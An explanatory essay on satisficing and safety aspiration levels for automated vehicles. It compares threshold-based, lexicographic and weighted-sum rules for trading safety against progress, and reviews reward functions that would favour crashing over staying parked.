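# Putting safety above progress with a threshold: satisficing and the safety aspiration level in autonomous driving

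## Safety, progress and the idea of good enough in driving

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In driving, it means setting a minimum level of safety, ruling out actions that fall below it, and choosing the remaining action that makes the most progress. Psychologists have used the idea to explain how people drive, and engineers have used it to program automated vehicles. The usual alternative is to give safety and progress fixed weights, add them up, and choose the action with the highest total.

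A driver who wants to turn right across the path of an oncoming car can turn now or wait, and the oncoming driver can speed up or slow down. Turning now gets the driver through the junction but leaves very little room between the cars if the other car speeds up. Waiting keeps that room but delays the driver. Even a skilled driver faces this conflict between safety and progress, because the driver has to wait for a gap that makes the turn safe.

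Safety and progress are two *objectives*: things the driver cares about, each with a score of its own. (Comfort is a common third, and it can stay out of the picture for now.) A *utility* is the number an action scores on one objective. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, compute a safety utility from the smallest distance between the two cars' paths, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a progress utility from the length of the path a car covers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the right turn, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, give the turning driver these scores:

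| The turning driver's action | Oncoming car speeds up | Oncoming car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | safety −0.9, progress 1 | safety 0.2, progress −0.5 |
| Wait | safety 0.5, progress 0.1 | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |

This is half of a *game table*. Each driver picks an action, and the two choices together determine the outcome. The full table would also list the oncoming driver's scores.

Suppose the oncoming car speeds up. Turning is better for progress and waiting is better for safety, so both actions are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other action is at least as good on every objective and better on one. If the oncoming car slows down, waiting is better on both objectives, so turning is no longer efficient. This result depends on turning's progress score of −0.5, which is strange because it lies outside the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier paper and because a driver who turns while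 the other car makes room should get further than one who stays put. If the score were 1, turning would be efficient whatever the oncoming car did. With either score, Pareto efficiency only narrows the options and doesn't settle what the driver should do when safety and progress conflict.

### Turning two scores into one choice

This requires an *aggregation*, a rule that turns several utilities into one ranking of the actions. A *fixed weighted sum* multiplies each utility by a constant weight and adds the results. In the example of the accelerating car, with a weight of 0.5 on each objective, waiting scores 0.3 and turning scores 0.05, so the driver waits. If the safety weight is lowered to 0.3 and the progress weight raised to 0.7, waiting scores 0.22 and turning scores 0.43. The driver now pulls out in front of the accelerating car, even though turning has a safety utility of −0.9. A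 weighted sum permits this because enough progress can offset any loss of safety.

A *lexicographic order* does not trade one goal against another. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A driver who ranks safety first compares the actions on safety and looks at progress only if they tie. In front of the accelerating car this driver waits, which seems right. But safety utilities hardly ever tie, so progress has almost no influence on the choice. If the oncoming car is far away, turning might have a safety utility of 0.88 and waiting 0.9. Few people would call that turn dangerous, yet the driver will wait as long as any car is in sight, because waiting is always slightly safer.

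Satisficing avoids this problem by setting a *safety aspiration level*, which Sarkar and her co-authors write as γ. This is the safety utility above which the driver stops asking for more safety. The driver chooses by progress among the actions that clear the level, but no amount of progress justifies an action below it. If γ is 0.4, both actions clear the level with the distant car, so progress decides and the driver turns. With the accelerating car, only waiting clears it, so the driver waits no matter how much progress the turn offers.

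A drawback of the rule is that it treats safety utilities of 0.41 and 0.99 as equally acceptable but 0.39 as unacceptable. It also needs to be defined carefully, because two natural formulas for it sometimes rank different actions first.

### What the other driver will do

So far we have assumed that the driver knows how the oncoming car will behave. Real drivers have to guess or choose without guessing, and a *reasoning model* is an assumption about which they do. In *best response*, the driver expects a particular action from the other car and picks the best action against it. If both drivers' actions are best responses to each other, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. In *maxmax* and *maxmin*, the driver holds no belief about what the other car will do and looks only at their own scores. A maxmax driver picks the action with the highest best-case score,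 while a maxmin driver picks the action with the highest worst-case score.

The choice of model can change the action even when the driver's priorities stay the same. Weigh safety and progress equally, and put the more plausible 1 in place of the −0.5. Turning then scores 0.05 if the oncoming car speeds up and 0.6 if it slows down; waiting scores 0.3 and 0.45. A driver who expects the other car to speed up waits, and one who expects it to slow down turns. The maxmax driver turns on the strength of the 0.6. The maxmin driver waits, because 0.3 is a better worst case than 0.05. (With the printed −0.5, every one of them waits.)

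It is therefore hard to infer a driver's priorities from their behaviour. A driver who turns in front of another car may care little for safety, or may be careful but confident that the other car would yield. Sarkar and colleagues call the task under-specified because different combinations of reasoning model and aggregation can explain the same observation.

### From house prices to traffic

The idea of good enough as a theory of choice goes back to 1955, when the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, ranks every outcome consistently and computes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is complex. As an example of what they might do instead, he described a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory.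 Psychologists already called such a boundary an *aspiration level*. A sensible seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next.

Simon extended the idea to choices with several objectives, which makes it relevant to driving. Somebody comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige has no common unit for the three. Simon proposed setting a separate minimum for each and counting any option that meets them all as satisfactory, because people generally lack "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off". This is still a good objection to the weighted sum. He also let the minimums rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce. For example, a driver stuck at a busy junction might eventually accept a gap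 as small as one they refused two minutes earlier.

Simon used the word "satisfice" for this kind of choice the following year. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the 1955 paper with the first formal procedure for a chooser of limited powers, and note that its basic procedures may yield no solution or more than one. A house seller can accept that, but a car in traffic has to do something, so a rule for driving must cover both the case where several actions are safe enough and the case where none is. When several options are satisfactory, Simon's chooser can stop at the first, whereas the turning driver satisfices on safety alone and then wants as much progress as possible.

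From the 1970s onwards, traffic psychologists developed similar levels for risk instead of price. Wilde argues in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Drivers become more careful when they perceive more risk than their target and bolder when they perceive less, so they use up a safety improvement through extra speed or mobility.

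In the zero-risk theory, which dates from 1974, risk matters to drivers only once it passes a threshold. Summala and Näätänen, in *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, describe drivers who pursue their destinations and other motives in a way that leaves them feeling no risk of an accident. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, favour this view over Wilde's. They argue that a driver who held risk at a target would have to follow one particular line, such as the centre of the lane, while real drivers wander within the lane and correct only when they need to. Their simulated driver tries to reach a desired speed while keeping its estimate of risk below a threshold.

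Sarkar and colleagues cite Wilde and the Irish psychologist Ray Fuller in support of the safety aspiration level, but γ looks more like the zero-risk threshold, since nothing pushes a driver with safety to spare back towards danger. In practice the two ideas are hard to tell apart, because a driver who wants progress will give up spare safety for speed whenever the road allows it, and will end up close to γ anyway. Both predict faster driving on wider lanes. Their predictions differ where giving up safety gains the driver nothing, which is roughly the case for position within the lane.

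Other psychologists proposed different things that drivers keep within limits. According to *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012), Fuller began with a theory of threat avoidance in 1984, later proposed that drivers regulate the difficulty of the task, chiefly through their speed, and in 2008 produced a version based on feelings of risk. Summala (2005), in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, proposed a comfort zone whose dimensions include safety margins, progress, rule following and the pleasure of driving, and called the result a satisficing model. In this model, drivers keep progress within an acceptable range rather than maximising it. None of these theories became dominant. Lewis-Evans reports a count of more than 1,400 traffic psychology papers from 1998 to 2008, of which only 15% used any recognisable theory.

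At Nissan's research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Erwin Boer and Michael Goodrich gave satisficing another meaning. In the late 1990s, Boer and Hoedemaeker's *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation* called a decision good enough if its total benefit exceeds its total cost, with each total calculated as a weighted sum. Speed, pleasure and the "kick of driving" count as benefits, while risk, workload, expense and the disapproval of others count as costs. This test is much looser than a safety level, since enough enjoyment can justify a more dangerous trip. *Designing Human-Centered Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2000) applied the same test to a system that stops cars from drifting out of their lane. The system may warn the driver or take over the steering only if the expected gain in safety outweighs the intrusion on the driver, and it discards any action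 if another is both safer and less intrusive. Boer later returned to fixed levels in *Satisficing curve negotiation* (2016), in which drivers protect a minimum time before they would cross the edge line, and slow down when they cannot maintain it at their current speed.

Meanwhile, computer scientists had arrived at thresholds through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The standard method needs a single reward. In 1998 Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári worked out how such a program could follow several criteria in order of importance, with a threshold beyond which doing better on a more important criterion earns no further reward. Changjian Li and Krzysztof Czarnecki applied this thresholded ordering to urban driving in 2019, and Czarnecki then used it in game theory with Atrisha Sarkar and Kate Larson. In the first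 of their two papers, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, they gave every simulated driver a γ between −1 and 1 and linked it to the psychologists' idea of a personal risk tolerance. In the 2023 paper, the source of the right-turn table, they instead estimated γ from what drivers did.

### Describing drivers and programming vehicles

Much of this history mixes two claims. The first, that drivers have a safety aspiration level, describes people and can be tested against records of their driving. The second, that an automated vehicle ought to have one, is a design proposal, which recorded driving cannot establish. A descriptive γ is whatever level accounts for what a driver did, so even a reckless driver has one. A prescriptive γ is a level that somebody chose and must defend by the collisions it prevents and the delays it causes.

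Summala and Näätänen give a reason to hesitate before copying the descriptive value of γ into the vehicle. With experience, they write, drivers' fear threshold shifts until they habitually keep margins that are too short and make objectively dangerous manoeuvres. A vehicle that took its γ from such drivers would drive the same way. Facts about people can still inform a design without setting its standard. For example, most drivers react to a surprise within 1.5 to 4 seconds, and Goodrich and Boer used this finding to argue that a warning improves safety most about 4 seconds before the car crosses the line.

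Simon thought that his definitions might serve both purposes, but not all of his reasons apply equally to machines. On his account, people satisfice partly because they have limited information and little capacity to compute. This reason is weaker for a vehicle, because an onboard computer can compare far more paths than a person can. The lack of weights for trading safety against progress remains a problem, since faster computing does not determine how many metres of progress a given loss of safety is worth.

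An automated car at the junction needs both kinds of γ. It needs an estimate of the level the oncoming driver actually applies, however low, to predict whether that driver will slow down. It also needs its own level, for which its designers are responsible, to decide whether to turn.

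## Writing the threshold rule and checking what it ranks first

Programming the threshold rule requires a safety scale, a progress scale, a level γ on the safety scale, and a formula that ranks the actions. Driving researchers and reinforcement-learning researchers use different formulas, but both call theirs lexicographic thresholding. With the same scores and the same γ, the two formulas usually rank the same action first, but at some ordinary junctions a driver following one would turn while a driver following the other would wait.

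### From metres to utilities

The safety utility depends on d, the smallest gap between the two cars' paths. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, convert d into this utility with the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and crosses 0 in the middle.

The midpoint of the curve, d*, is a minimum safe gap, which they choose separately for each task, such as a left or a right turn. People disagree about how much room is safe, so Sarkar and Czarnecki let the midpoint vary from driver to driver. A driver whose own midpoint is θ has the curve erf((d − θ) / σ√2). If θ follows a normal distribution with mean d* and spread σ, the average of all these curves is another error function, only flatter:

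safety utility = erf((d − d*) / 2σ)

A gap of exactly d* therefore scores 0. A larger gap scores above 0, and a smaller one scores below.

For progress, they divide the length of the car's path by 100 metres and cap the result at 1:

progress utility = min(path length / 100 m, 1)

Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, explains that 100 metres is roughly the distance across the intersection in the study. A car that stands still scores 0 rather than −1 because a driver who stops briefly for someone else may still feel that they are making progress. The cap gives the progress scale its own good-enough level, since the driver gains nothing extra from a path longer than 100 metres.

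These formulas convert the scores in the right-turn table into distances. Suppose d* is 5 metres and σ is 2 metres. Turning in front of the accelerating car, which has a safety utility of −0.9, then means passing about 35 centimetres from it. Waiting has a safety utility of 0.5 and leaves 6.9 metres. The progress scores are harder to believe, because a score of 1 means covering 100 metres. Over the five seconds that Sarkar and Czarnecki's drivers plan ahead, this requires an average of 72 km/h, far too fast for a right turn. The table is best read as an illustration, although Sarkar describes its values as derived from prototype paths.

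The inequalities that Sarkar and colleagues work through in their text use the same eight numbers as the figure, including the odd progress score of −0.5, so the slip isn't in the figure alone. Yet the progress formula depends only on the driver's own path. If turning has a single prototype path, it should earn the same progress whether the oncoming car speeds up or slows down, which is another reason to replace the −0.5 with 1.

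### What a level means on the road

A level such as γ = 0.4 says little until somebody converts it back into metres. Solving the safety formula for d shows that an action clears the level when

d > d* + 2σ · erf⁻¹(γ)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. With d* at 5 metres, the required gap depends on the spread as follows:

| Level γ | σ = 1 m | σ = 2 m | σ = 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
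| −0.5 | 4.0 m | 3.1 m | 1.2 m |
| 0 | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.4 | 5.7 m | 6.5 m | 8.0 m |
| 0.8 | 6.8 m | 8.6 m | 12.2 m |

Only γ = 0 gives the same distance in every column. A level of 0.8 requires almost twice as much room with the widest spread as with the narrowest, while at negative levels a wider spread makes the driver less demanding. The distance also depends on the midpoint, d*. If a designer sets d* to 5 metres for one task and 3 metres for another, a driver with the same γ accepts gaps that differ by 2 metres. It therefore makes little sense to compare values of γ between studies or manoeuvres without knowing the curves used.

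The same increase in γ also adds more to the required gap near the ends of the scale. With a spread of 2 metres, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.49 adds about 0.4 metres, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.6 metres. A collision, where the gap is zero, scores −0.92 with this spread and −0.62 with a spread of 4 metres. With the wider spread, a driver with a γ of −0.7 would therefore count a collision as safe enough.

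The extreme levels remove the threshold. A driver with γ = 1 always seeks more safety, since no action scores above 1. A driver with γ = −1 accepts any gap, even a gap of zero, and considers only progress. Sarkar and colleagues included both among the five levels they gave their simulated drivers (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1).

### Two formulas for one idea

Write s for an action's safety utility and p for its progress utility. The *switch formula*, which Sarkar and colleagues use to describe human drivers, gives each action a single score:

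- score = s, if s is at most γ
- score = p, if s is above γ

The driver picks the action with the highest score. The formula is appealing partly because it gives each action a single number, as standard game theory requires.

The *clipped comparison* comes from the reinforcement-learning work of Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, state it formally. It does not score actions one by one. It cuts every safety utility off at γ, replacing s by min(s, γ), and then compares two actions:

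- if one has the higher clipped safety, it wins
- if their clipped safety is equal, the one with more progress wins

Actions that reach the level all have a clipped safety of exactly γ, so they tie on safety and the rule ranks them by progress. The two formulas treat an action exactly at γ differently. Tercan and Prabhu count an objective as satisfied when it is at or above its threshold, but the switch formula still ranks such an action by its safety. This difference will rarely matter with measured distances.

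### Where the formulas disagree

The calculations that follow apply the two published formulas to small examples. They are not a result that Sarkar and colleagues report.

Suppose the safety aspiration level γ is 0.4, action A has safety 0.5 and progress 0.1, and action B has safety 0.3 and progress 0.9. A meets the level, so the switch formula scores it by its progress, 0.1. B falls below the level, so the formula scores it by its safety, 0.3. The driver therefore picks B, even though B is not safe enough. The clipped comparison caps safety at γ, which gives A 0.4 and B 0.3, so the driver picks A.

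B's large progress plays no part in its win, because it never enters the calculation. If B made no progress, it would still score 0.3 and win, even though A would then be both safer and faster. A fixed weighted sum cannot make this mistake, because as long as both weights are positive, an action that is worse on both objectives always gets a lower total. With equal weights, the sum does favour the original B, by 0.6 to 0.3, since B's progress outweighs its lower safety.

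The right-turn table contains the same problem. When the oncoming car slows down, waiting (safety 0.8, progress 0.1) beats turning (safety 0.2, printed progress −0.5) on both objectives, so every sensible rule should have the driver wait:

| Driver's level γ | Switch score, wait | Switch score, turn | Choice under the switch formula | Choice under the clipped comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | wait | wait |
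| from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | turn | wait |
| 0.8 or above | 0.8 | 0.2 | wait | wait |

A driver with γ = 0.1 waits. If the same driver is more cautious, with γ = 0.3, the driver turns, even though the turn no longer meets the level. Replacing −0.5 with the more plausible 1 does not fix this. Both formulas then have the driver turn for levels below 0.2, which is reasonable because the turn is safe enough and faster. But for levels between 0.2 and 0.8, the switch formula still ranks the turn first, while the clipped comparison still ranks waiting first.

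The error also arises for drivers who hold no belief about the other car. A maxmax driver with γ = 0.4 compares the best switch score of each action, which is 0.1 for waiting and 0.2 for turning. This driver turns, even though turning does not meet the safety aspiration level whatever the oncoming car does. A maxmin driver waits, since turning could score −0.9. Anyone who uses the switch formula to estimate γ from observed choices may therefore attribute to a driver a level that the driver's own action does not meet.

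### The cause, and some repairs

When only some actions clear the safety level, the switch formula compares the progress of those that clear it with the safety of those that don't. It treats 0.3 of safety as more than 0.1 of progress, although the two are different quantities and share a scale only because both have a maximum of 1. This problem doesn't arise when every action clears the level, because all the scores are progress, or when none does, because all the scores are safety.

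Even then, an unsafe action ranks first only if its safety utility is higher than the progress of every safe action. At γ = 0.4 this cannot happen if some safe action covers more than 40 metres. It can happen when the safe choice is to wait or creep forward, as it usually is for a driver looking for a gap.

An unsafe action also cannot outrank a safe one when γ is 0 or lower and progress is never negative. Unsafe actions then score at most 0 and safe ones at least 0, so at worst they tie at 0. Of the five levels that Sarkar and colleagues simulated, only γ = 0.5 could allow an unsafe action to rank higher. The others are 0 or lower, except γ = 1, where every action's score is its safety.

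The error is also limited in size. As long as progress is never negative, an unsafe action can beat a safe one only if its safety utility is positive, which requires a gap wider than d*. With the illustrative curve (d* of 5 metres, σ of 2 metres), a γ of 0.4, and a waiting action with progress 0.1, the wrongly chosen turn would leave between 5.4 and 6.5 metres when the driver wanted 6.5. The switch formula therefore does not rank a near-collision above a safe alternative. The remaining error may be tolerable in a model of human behaviour, but it would be a fault in a vehicle, because no action below the safety aspiration level should win while another action meets it.

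The simplest repair is to use the clipped comparison. A designer who needs a single score can keep the switch formula but give unsafe actions s − γ instead of s. In the first example, A still scores 0.1 and B drops to −0.1. For an unsafe action, s − γ is never positive, so if progress is never negative, a safe action can't score below an unsafe one. Adding 1 to the progress of every safe action instead has the same effect. A designer who knows the required gap in advance can also centre the safety curve on it. If the driver must keep 6.5 metres, setting d* to 6.5 metres makes γ = 0, where the original formula works.

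All of these repairs lose one detail of the clipped comparison, which lets progress decide between two unsafe actions that are equally safe. On a continuous scale, there may be no single score that reproduces this ordering, which matters for planners that choose actions by optimizing a single score. The repaired scores also need care when a driver weighs outcomes by their probability. Adding 1 or 10 to the scores of safe actions gives the same ranking when outcomes are certain, but in an average the added number acts as a penalty for missing the safety level, and somebody has to choose its size.

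### Strict order, fixed level and slack

Removing the safety aspiration level gives the strict lexicographic order. The 2025 paper *Beyond Scalar Rewards* says this order assumes that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is worth more than a large gain on the second. The assumption is meant for critical safety requirements, where it may be right.

This order is too strict in traffic, as the example of the distant car showed. A designer can relax it with either a fixed threshold, which requires a set amount of safety, or a *slack*, which requires safety within some tolerance of the best available action. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who wants to arrive within 30 minutes (a fixed threshold) or to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip (a slack). According to their review, Li and Czarnecki's 2019 study of urban driving, from which Sarkar and colleagues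 took their aggregation, used slacks instead of fixed thresholds.

In the following four situations turning always makes more progress than waiting. The level is 0.4 and the slack is 0.1.

| Safety of turning | Safety of waiting | Strict order | Fixed level | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.90 | wait | turn | turn |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | wait | turn | wait |
| −0.30 | −0.25 | wait | wait | turn |
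| −0.90 | 0.50 | wait | wait | wait |

In the second row, the turn is safe by the driver's own standard, but a driver with a slack refuses it because waiting is much safer. In the third row, both actions are dangerous, and a driver with a slack takes the more dangerous one because it is almost as safe as the other. A slack limits how much safety the driver gives up for progress but does not guarantee any amount of safety, which is a serious weakness for a vehicle that has to keep a minimum distance.

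With a slack, whether an action is acceptable also depends on the other actions available. Suppose turning has safety 0.6 and waiting has 0.65, so turning is within the slack. If the driver notices a third option, such as pulling over, with safety 0.95, turning becomes unacceptable although nothing about it has changed. Under a fixed level, turning passes in both cases.

The slack has to be measured from the safest action, as in the definition, not between each pair of actions. Suppose a driver can take a junction at three speeds: slow (safety 0.90, progress 0.1), medium (0.82, 0.5) and fast (0.74, 0.9). If two speeds count as equally safe whenever their safety differs by less than 0.1, the preferences form a cycle: medium beats slow on progress, fast beats medium on progress, and slow beats fast on safety. If the slack is measured from the safest speed, any speed with safety of at least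 0.80 is acceptable, and the driver picks medium. The clipped comparison cannot produce a cycle because it caps every action's safety at the same value.

### Progress subject to a safety constraint

Engineers often write the same requirement as a constrained problem, maximising p subject to s ≥ γ. If some action satisfies the constraint, this gives the same answer as the clipped comparison. Every action that satisfies it has a clipped safety of γ, the highest possible value, so the clipped comparison chooses among those actions by progress. As long as the constraint can be met, an engineer can therefore use standard methods for constrained optimisation.

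The rule also has to define s when safety varies over time. Sarkar and colleagues add up the utilities of successive two-second steps over a six-second horizon, give later steps less weight, and rescale the sum to the range of a single step. If the steps are weighted equally instead, a path with step utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3 averages 0.5 and clears a level of 0.4, although the cars spend two seconds closer than the minimum safe gap. An average suits a model of a driver's overall impression of a manoeuvre, but the lowest step utility is a better candidate for s in a rule meant to prevent collisions.

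When the other car's behavior is uncertain, it also matters whether the driver clips safety before or after averaging. Suppose a turn has a 90% chance of safety 0.9 and a 10% chance of safety −0.9. Its average safety is 0.72, well above 0.4. But if the driver clips each outcome first, the good outcome counts only as 0.4 and the average falls to 0.27. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, points out that the order of these steps generally changes the result for nonlinear rules such as thresholds, but not for a weighted sum.

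With clipping first, the average reaches γ only if every possible outcome does, so a one-in-a-million bad outcome is enough to fail an action. With averaging first, plenty of room in likely outcomes can make up for a crash in an unlikely one, which is what the threshold was supposed to prevent. A designer can avoid both problems by limiting the probability that safety falls below γ, but must then choose the maximum allowed probability as well as γ.

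### When no action is safe enough

Sometimes every option falls short of the safety threshold, for example when another car has run a red light. The constrained problem then has no solution, so its designer has to add a rule for the emergency, which the other methods already have. Under the clipped comparison, every action's safety utility is below the cut-off, so clipping changes none of them and the driver takes the safest action. The switch formula and the strict order lead to the same action. A driver who allows some slack in safety takes the fastest of the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest.

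Taking the safest action is a sensible default, but it brings back the main defect of the strict order. Suppose a car has stopped halfway across a junction and can either stay, with safety 0.39, or clear the junction, with safety 0.38. At γ = 0.4, both options fall just short of the threshold, so the car stays because of a difference of 0.01. If both had scored 0.02 more, it would have driven on. A small slack that applies only below the threshold would remove this abrupt change. Alternatively, the threshold could fall when no option reaches it, as Simon proposed for aspiration levels in general.

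Sarkar and colleagues use a version of the falling level in one of their models of human drivers. They first compute the action that a fully rational driver with the same γ would take in equilibrium. An actual driver may then take any action whose safety is at least the smaller of γ and the safety of that equilibrium action. If γ is 0.4 and the equilibrium action has a safety of only 0.1, the driver may take any action with a safety of 0.1 or more.

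However, the equilibrium comes from the switch formula, so the error described above can lower the level unnecessarily. With actions A and B, the equilibrium action would be B, so the requirement would drop from 0.4 to 0.3 and B would count as satisfactory, even though A meets the original level.

The same paper contains a cruder fallback. An accommodating driver, as the paper calls it, chooses at random among the ways of waiting that reach the driver's aspiration level. If none does, the driver picks a way of proceeding at random, without checking that it is any safer than waiting. This may be a realistic description of impatient people, but it would be a poor instruction for a vehicle.

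A vehicle with several safety requirements may be able to meet only some of them. Sarkar and Czarnecki, for instance, score pedestrians separately from cars. A path scores −1 if the vehicle fails to wait for a pedestrian who has the right of way, and 1 otherwise. If the vehicle cannot both wait for the pedestrian and keep its distance from the car behind, it needs a rule for which requirement comes first.

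Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure that checks whether the most important constraint is achievable, then adds the others in order of importance until they can no longer all be met together. The order makes no difference when all the constraints can be met. They contrast this with an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya, which ignores the most violated constraints until a solution exists. That method doesn't take importance into account, so it could drop the constraint that protects the pedestrian.

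### Adding comfort

Comfort, which usually means gentle braking, acceleration and steering, can be added to the same clipped comparison as another objective. Dornheim writes the rule as a recursion for any number of objectives. It first compares two actions on the most important objective, with each value clipped at that objective's threshold. If the clipped values differ, the action with the higher value ranks first. If they tie, the rule compares the actions on the next objective. The last objective has no threshold, so more of it is always better.

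Sarkar and colleagues give safety, then progress, then comfort as an example of such an order. Progress is no longer last in this order, so it needs a level of its own. Suppose the driver can choose among three actions, with comfort scored from 0 to 1:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn briskly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Turn gently | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

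Waiting, turning gently and turning briskly all meet a safety level of 0.4. Without a level for progress, the driver turns briskly, and comfort would matter only if two actions made exactly the same progress. With a progress level of 0.5, both turns are fast enough, so the driver takes the gentle one. Waiting is more comfortable still, but the driver rules it out on progress before comparing comfort. If comfort ranked above progress and had no level, the driver would wait at every junction, because waiting is always the most comfortable action.

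Extending the switch formula in the same way, so that an action scores its comfort once it clears both levels, lets the error occur in another place. Turning briskly would score its comfort, 0.2. Creeping forward safely with progress 0.4 would fail the progress level but score 0.4, and so rank above turning briskly. Separate score bands prevent this. An unsafe action still scores s, a safe but slow one scores 1 + p, and one that clears both levels scores 2 + c, where c is its comfort.

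A designer may not be able to justify a full ranking of the objectives. Comfort and progress, in particular, have no obvious order. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) give an automated vehicle a preorder over its objectives, which lets some objectives share a rank or stay unranked. (This is a different paper from the 2025 one with the same main title.) With a preorder, safety can come first while neither progress nor comfort ranks above the other. When those two conflict, the designer still needs a level, a weight or another rule to choose between them.

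## Choosing between a threshold and a fixed weighted sum

A fixed weighted sum lets progress make up for lost safety at a fixed rate. If the safety weight is w and the progress weight is 1 − w, a gain of w / (1 − w) units of progress offsets the loss of one unit of safety. With equal weights, one unit of progress offsets one unit of safety. Sarkar and Czarnecki use scales on which a unit of progress is 100 metres of path, so 50 metres would then offset the loss of half a unit of safety.

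A fixed weighted sum trades safety for progress at the same rate at every level of danger. On the earlier illustrative safety curve, with a minimum safe gap of 5 metres and a spread of 2 metres, a driver loses half a unit of safety by passing another car at 6.5 metres instead of 9.7 (from 0.9 to 0.4), and the same amount by passing at 35 centimetres instead of 3.5 metres (from −0.4 to −0.9). With equal weights, 50 metres of extra progress makes up for either loss, even though the first pass is comfortable and the second is a near-collision.

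The closer the cars get, the less progress it takes to offset a small reduction in the gap, because the curve flattens out towards −1. Offsetting a reduction of 10 centimetres takes 2.8 metres of progress at a gap of 5 metres, but only 0.7 metres at a gap of 35 centimetres.

Economists don't usually expect people to trade one good for another at a constant rate. National Academies Press' *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to a US report on speed limits, plots the risk of a trip against its duration and draws lines through the combinations that a traveller would find equally good. The lines are curved, so the extra risk a traveller would accept to save a minute varies along them. They also stop at a small maximum risk, which no rational traveller would exceed even if the trip took no time. A fixed weighted sum would give straight lines and no maximum risk. The appendix's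 lines come from theory, not measurement, and it suggests that drivers mostly follow rules of thumb from past experience instead of working out the trade-off on each trip.

### Crashes that published rewards would accept

In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines how much a crash counts against progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them closely, asking their authors for missing details. It estimated the total reward each of the 10 would give for three trips, in which the car stays parked, reaches its destination, or drives well until it crashes halfway. The calculation was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

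One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper about driving through a roundabout. The car gains points equal to its speed in metres per second every tenth of a second, and loses 10 points for a collision. At 5 metres per second, it regains those 10 points in about two tenths of a second. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway gets about 600 points, while one that stays parked until time runs out loses 50.

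The other two rewards do rank staying parked above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes they would tolerate among successful trips. Driving and staying parked come out equal when

successful trips per crash = (parked total − crash total) / (success total − parked total)

One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −1 for staying parked, −10.1 for a crash and 0.8 for a success. The formula gives a break-even point of 9.1 / 1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 0.11 km. The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, breaks even at about 25 successes per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km. According to Knox and colleagues, even under this stricter reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at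 least as well by driving as by staying parked.

The comparison in kilometres is somewhat unfair, because both routes are very short and cover only places where crashes tend to happen. Also, one of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was written for a racing video game. But one crash in every six crossings is still unacceptable.

These results show that designers chose bad weights for crashes, but a good one may still exist. To make the intersection reward break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate, its designers would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. A weighted sum can include a penalty that large, but a program trained with it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the program improves. In practice, all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their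 rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, so the crash penalty depended partly on what made learning easy.

Later work contains similar trade-offs. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed simply added the terms together, and that designers who used weights had no intuitive guide for setting them. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0, driving breaks even under Knox's formula at 0.4 successes per collision with a vehicle, so it would still score higher than staying parked if the car hit another vehicle on almost five trips out of seven. This calculation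 leaves out the smaller rewards along the way and any safety limit that the method applies outside the reward.

A fixed weighted sum can give safety too much weight or too little. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several older reward functions and reports that one that only penalises collisions produces cars that barely move, while another that favours speed and overtaking leads to more collisions.

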